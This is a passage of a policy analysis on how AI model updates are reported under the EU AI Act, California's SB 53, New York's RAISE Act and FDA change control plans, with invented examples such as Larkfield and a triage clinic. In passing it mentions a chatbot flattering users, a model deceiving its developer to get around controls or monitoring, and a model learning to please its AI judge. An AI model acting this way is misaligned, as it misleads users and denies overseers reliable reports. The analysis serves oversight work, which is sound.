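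The AI Act itself defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, chiefly high-risk ones. It means a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. This definition is more useful for oversight because it is based on the effect of the change. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients, so the definition could eventually cover the hypothetical clinic's assistant. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

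### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws on the amendment and on the comparison in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

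| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Public report on a new or "substantially modified" model | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Extra duties | For companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
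| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The public report can be short, and a system card is enough if it contains the required information. Every covered developer must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Companies above the revenue threshold must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

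Neither state requires a developer to send the report to anyone before release, and the developer can publish it at the same time as the model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can do this before publishing anything.

The clinic would have no duties under either law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host or build on other developers' models fall outside New York's definition. Neither law requires the developer to warn the clinic directly.

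New York's original law would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required an independent audit every year. The amendment removed both provisions. But it also moved oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and gave that office broad power to write rules, including the ability to consider additional reporting requirements.

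#### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

Neither state defines the phrase. Instead, a company above the revenue threshold must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report substantial modifications but don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may have no definition to hold them to.

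A good reason to leave the definition to companies is that legislators would struggle to write a test that still made sense after two years of technical progress. But a company can rewrite its definition, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. It could therefore loosen the definition on March 1, release an update without a report on March 2 and explain the new definition on March 31.

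The penalties may also encourage large developers to write vague frameworks, because both states can fine them for failing to follow their own. If a company promises a new report whenever a safety score falls by five points, anyone with the scores can prove that it broke the promise, which would be much harder if it had only promised to use expert judgement. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the biggest companies. Under the EU's 3% limit, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million.

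### One update under all three laws

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, updates its chatbot on Monday, February 1, 2027, after New York's law has taken effect. It leaves the weights unchanged but adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to be more encouraging, and a new safety filter that blocks fewer harmless medical questions. As a result, the share of obviously bad plans that the chatbot praises rises from 5% to 20%. Larkfield has signed the European code, and its model and revenue are large enough for every duty in California and New York to apply.

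| Law | Who must hear about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if Larkfield knows about the flattery and considers it material | The AI Office | By February 8, if Larkfield approves the new report on the day of release |
| EU, if Larkfield doesn't know or considers it minor | Nobody at release | Possibly later, after a discovery or a serious incident |
| California | Nobody, unless Larkfield's framework counts this as a substantial modification | By February 1, if it does |
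| New York | The same as California | The same as California |

In Europe, the answer depends on whether more flattery materially changes systemic risk. The code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and Larkfield wasn't trying to manipulate anyone. But companies also have to consider risks to public mental health, and the code's grounds for an update include a material change in a model's tendencies. For a product with millions of users, a rise from 5% to 20% should require a new assessment, though Larkfield's lawyers could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

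The case is much weaker under the two state laws, which define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A chatbot that harms thousands of people one at a time doesn't meet this definition. Larkfield would probably also argue that it had modified only the product around the model.

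If the new filter also lets through more questions about biological weapons, the European code clearly requires a full assessment before release, because Larkfield has weakened a safeguard against one of the risks the code names. In California and New York, the answer still depends on Larkfield's framework. That framework has to cover safeguards against catastrophic risk, so Larkfield would have trouble defending a definition that left out such a change.

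None of the laws requires Larkfield to warn the people who use the chatbot. By contrast, Abraham and Bucknall's proposed component trigger would require a public entry for both the prompt and the filter, regardless of how Larkfield judged their effects.

#### How outsiders might still find out

The European code gives outsiders two other ways to learn of the problem. Signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code removes much of the legal uncertainty that providers' terms create for these evaluators. However, an evaluator who doesn't know that Larkfield changed the prompt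 on February 1 may have no old answers to compare with the new ones.

The other way is an incident report. If Larkfield learns that the chatbot's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it has 15 days to tell the AI Office, or 10 days if it led to a death. These reports can reveal a pattern only after people have been hurt.

### Models that only staff can use

A developer's employees often use a model before outsiders know it exists. They can give it access to internal code and computers, where a fault may do damage even if the model is never released. One unreleased model was involved in the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in summer 2026.

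In California and New York, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger the public report. California's SB 53 separately requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

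The three months between summaries can cover the whole time a company uses a model internally before releasing it. If a company sends a summary on January 31, lets its staff start using a new model on February 10 and releases it on April 25, the next summary is due around April 30, five days after the release. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, and officials may share them only with people who need to know. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help a thief or an attacker, but independent researchers need to know a model exists before they can prepare tests for it.

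The state can learn of serious incidents inside a company sooner. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that discovers such an incident must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, even if it has not released the model.

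In Europe, the Article 52 notice can reach the Commission before staff start using a model, because it depends on the size of the training run, not on a release. But the model report, which contains the test results, isn't due until the model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore know for months that a company had a large new model without learning how its staff were using it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The first review is well timed because it could stop a dangerous model before employees connect it to anything important. But OpenAI can change its own rule, and an internal review is no substitute for telling an overseer. A short confidential notice to a regulator on the day that widespread staff use begins would be a small burden on the company and would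 give the regulator time to ask for access.

### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the 30-day testing window is voluntary. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley. The main proposals before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would learn about a model:

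- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company would have to come to the government first, so the regulator would always get notice.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see models that only staff use, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.
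- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also allow the government to block a model, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Any of the three would give an overseer the power to stop a release, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide.

### Should developers have to report every change?

The first argument for a broad duty is that a duty covering only the changes a developer considers important will miss those whose importance the developer has failed to see. Under all three laws, a developer largely judges for itself whether a change is material, and the episodes of 2025 and 2026 show how unreliable that judgement can be. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to improve the model's personality, and Anthropic's tests found no harm in an instruction to write less.

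A broad duty would also help after something goes wrong. If Larkfield had to record every change to its prompts and filters, someone investigating a complaint from February could see what changed that month. Developers need such records to manage their own software, so much of the work would be publishing or sending them.

Reviewing these reports could take regulators a lot of time. If nine large developers each reported 20 changes a month, regulators would receive 2,160 reports a year. At two days per report, the work would take about 20 full-time staff, who could easily miss a dangerous change among the harmless ones. The AI Office is already short of people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models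 by 2030.

But one person could handle the reports if the regulator examined one in 20 and kept the rest for investigations. The sample would have to include some changes that developers had called minor, or developers would soon learn that calling a change minor avoids scrutiny.

A more serious objection is that notice periods would delay fixes to harmful models, since a fix is itself a change. When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the flattery, a two-week notice rule would have kept hundreds of millions of people on the worse version. The law can avoid this by letting companies make urgent safety fixes at once and report them within three days. New York's lawmakers assumed that companies could write a basic report that quickly when they set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

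Some companies would call ordinary updates safety fixes to avoid the wait. Even a real fix can have side effects. The new classifier in Fable 5, for example, flagged harmless coding requests more often. A developer that uses the exception should therefore have to test the change afterwards and send the regulator the results.

A badly designed duty could also encourage companies to save up small changes and release them together so that they file fewer reports. This would make faults harder to trace, because changes can interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update. Requiring a separate line for each component, even when several are released on the same day, would remove most of the advantage of combining them.

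Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle because SB 53 already lets companies redact confidential parts of their published documents. Companies that do so must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years.

On balance, the better rule would require developers to log every change to a model, prompt or filter on the day it takes effect, but to warn a regulator in advance only when the change weakens a safeguard or moves a published test score by more than a fixed amount. New York's new office could try this without another vote in the legislature, since it can consider additional reporting requirements from January 2027.

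## Changes approved in advance: the US rules for AI medical devices

Laws on frontier AI largely leave developers to decide which of their own changes matter. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can instead agree in advance with the regulator on which changes it may make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. It can then release any update that meets those terms without another review.

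### A new review for every significant change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most higher-risk medical devices before companies sell them, and software that helps diagnose or monitor patients can count as a device. A maker generally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An AI model can improve whenever its maker collects more data and retrains it, but each retraining could require another application. Makers can avoid applying by leaving the model unchanged, even as patients and clinical practice change. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, makers in Europe often do this.

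The FDA proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. A maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't sell a poor product on the promise of fixing it later.

The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek an injunction.

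### What a plan contains

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, how often the maker expects to make them, and whether software will apply them automatically.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
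- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose parts had each looked beneficial alone, shows why the combination matters.

The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it, so that small declines don't add up unnoticed over several updates.

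If an update misses a pass mark and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and doesn't release the update. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if the cause was something like a corrupted data file, but the maker runs the investigation, and every repeat is another chance to pass by luck. An update that is only just bad enough to fail has a 5% chance of passing a typical test on one attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three.

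The FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices to show where a plan ends:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining reduces false alarms, and detection stays within the agreed margin | No |
| The same monitor | The retrained model can also predict instability, and the maker wants to advertise this | Yes |
| Ventilator software | The maker carries out a planned retraining but checks it against a different reference standard | Yes |
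| Skin lesion software for doctors | The software works with new smartphones that meet the agreed camera specifications | No |
| The same skin software | The maker releases a version for patients | Yes |

The monitor's new ability is an improvement, but its maker still has to go back to the FDA because nobody had agreed on how to test it.

### One update, from plan to label

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports how its maker, IMVARIA, tested version 2 under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

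Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the software detects) or specificity (the share of patients without it that the software correctly rules out).

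Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the test didn't prove that version 2 was better. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the figures imply that version 2 corrected eight errors and made two new ones.

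The pass mark was fairly lenient. With this many patients, a version whose true detection rate was five points lower would probably have passed too. IMVARIA also reused the patients from its validation of version 1. None of them were in the training data, but a company that tried many versions on the same 300 people and released the one that scored highest would be choosing partly by luck.

The FDA's guidance says the device's label should disclose that the device has a plan, describe each change the maker has made and the data behind it, and give the current performance. A doctor using Fibresolve would need to know, for example, that its answer now depends partly on a breathing test. The guidance sets no minimum time between telling users about a change and switching them to the changed version. It recommends leaving unreleased changes off the label, because they could confuse people. But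 it does recommend listing planned changes in the device's public summary, so a doctor can find out what kind of update may come but not necessarily when.

### How many devices have plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those 28, 15 were radiology devices. The count doesn't measure how strict the pass marks are or how often updates have failed them. Public summaries may not help much, since only 46% of those for the 168 devices reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the people in the data, details an outsider would need to judge whether a test covered the right patients.

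The European Union may adopt similar plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that these plans would cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies, which is often impossible for innovative AI.

### Agreed tests compared with a fixed wait

A fixed waiting period delays good and bad updates equally. When it ends, the provider can release the update even if someone has found a fault, unless another rule prevents it. Under a plan approved in advance, the maker can release a routine update as soon as it passes the required tests, but can't release one that fails, however long it has waited.

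Agreeing on the tests early also shortens the work. The hypothetical clinic needs 18 days to check a new version of its triage assistant, including four to interpret the results and six to rewrite its instructions. Suppose its supplier had agreed not to switch the clinic to any version that was more than ten percentage points worse at recognising emergencies. The new version, which recognises 75% of emergencies instead of 90%, would fail at once, and the clinic would stay on the old version with no instructions to rewrite. Access and testing would take eight days, which fits within the 14 days' notice if the new version is available from day 0.

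The clinic also needs enough cases for a harmless update to usually pass. It can calculate the number with the standard sample-size formula for comparing two rates, using the margin in place of the difference between them. If both versions succeed 90% of the time, and the clinic sets a ten-point margin, a one-sided 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing, it needs 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.01, or about 111 cases per version. Its 120 past emergencies are just enough, although roughly one harmless update in five would still fail.

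The main weakness of agreed tests is that they cover only what somebody thought to include.

| Change | A 30-day wait with access to the new version | A plan with agreed pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025) | Outsiders would probably have found it, but OpenAI could have launched anyway | Would have stopped it only if a pass mark covered flattery |
| Claude Code's instruction to write less (April 2026) | Outsiders might have missed a 3% drop | Would have stopped it only with broad tests and a margin below 3% |
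| Claude's server faults (August 2025) | No help, because Anthropic didn't know about them | No help before release, though monitoring afterwards might have caught them sooner |
| An urgent safety fix | Late, unless the rule has an exception | Can go out the same day, if the plan covers it and it passes |

Under a plan, the maker runs the tests and keeps the results, so outsiders can't look for faults that nobody listed, as they could during a waiting period. The FDA doesn't review each update, and may see only a summary of past changes when the maker next applies for something else. But the plan adds a firm rule for stopping a change, which most early testers of AI models don't have.

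### Devices built on another company's model

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The discussion paper is not guidance and doesn't change policy. The options for handling later changes range from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before each change, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

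The agency would evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model. After an update, the maker could repeat the device's pre-sale tests. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten areas these tests might cover, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose and expressing uncertainty. Change control plans are one possible way to handle updates, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes the FDA's concern that makers may struggle to specify such changes fully in advance.

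A device maker has even less control when another company runs the model. Suppose a firm sells the clinic's triage assistant as an authorised device, and the model's developer gives two weeks' notice that an alias will point to a new model. If the plan doesn't cover that model, the firm may need FDA authorisation before using it, which it is unlikely to get in two weeks. The firm can stay on a fixed snapshot, but only until the developer retires it. If the FDA took 90 days to review the new version, Anthropic's 60-day minimum notice would run out first, while OpenAI's six months would leave about three months to prepare and test the replacement.

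The FDA has asked how device makers should detect changes that a model's developer makes. In 2024, Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night. The test is cheap and would catch large changes, but patients could use a changed model for most of a day before it did. Innolitics now advises device makers to negotiate with their suppliers for fixed model versions and notice of changes.

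The FDA has also suggested that model developers could file confidential information with it, including "update notification commitments", for device makers to cite in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the agency recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose more. A developer that wants hospital customers might still file, because doing so would make its model easier for device makers to build on. The most useful commitment in the file would be a set number of days' notice of updates.

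Makers can also limit what a device's language model decides. UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for conversation, while a fixed protocol governs the medical decisions, according to Innolitics. An update to the language model can't change the protocol, but the updated model could misinterpret a patient's answer and pass on the wrong information.

### Whether a chatbot could have such a plan

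Every medical device has an intended use, so its maker knows what to test. A general-purpose chatbot may give legal advice, write code and comfort a grieving person. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) argues that, even within medicine, the FDA's existing framework, including change control plans, doesn't fully account for models that people can adapt to many tasks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should derive pass marks for devices that give varying answers and may keep changing.

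The number of tests is a smaller obstacle than it appears. If a plan has 200 independent pass marks and a harmless update has an 80% chance of meeting each, the update will almost never meet them all. Raising each chance to 99.9% gives it an 82% chance of passing everything. With a ten-point margin and a success rate of 90%, reaching 99.9% takes about 400 cases per behaviour instead of 111, or 80,000 for each version. At ten answers a second, a computer could collect each version's answers in just over two hours.

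The margin needs to be much tighter for rare harms, because a ten-point margin would allow the rate at which a chatbot encourages self-harm to rise from 0.1% to 10%. Checking that the rise is no more than a tenth of a point would take about 45,000 test cases for that behaviour alone, which is practical if a computer can grade them reliably.

Side effects that a plan doesn't list are harder to deal with. Pope and colleagues' edit to a Llama model might well have been allowed under a plan for correcting facts, but it also made the model more likely to justify deception.

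Three proposals from 2026 address parts of the problem:

- *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) maps the parts of an FDA plan onto ways of altering a trained model, such as fine-tuning, merging models or making one forget something. This would help a developer describe a change precisely, but not predict its effects.
- *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) treats the accuracy of a regularly retrained system as a property of the training recipe, because a test of one version doesn't describe the next. A claim about how often the recipe fails would cover versions that don't exist yet, as a change control plan does.
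- *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers updates that an AI judge has selected. It proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each one under the plan's protocol. A model can learn to please its judge without helping patients, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users.

None of these would let a developer list every possible side effect, so a workable plan for a chatbot would have to be narrow. It could cover routine changes, such as a faster server or a small edit to the system prompt, and set pass marks for known risks such as flattery and missed emergencies. It could also require a search for unexpected differences, like the one Pope and colleagues designed, and exclude any update with a large unexplained difference. The developer would then have to give outsiders access to the new version and wait for their results before releasing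 it.

No regulator currently authorises chatbots the way the FDA authorises devices, so a developer's plan would begin as a voluntary promise. A large developer could make it enforceable by putting it in the safety framework that California and New York require.
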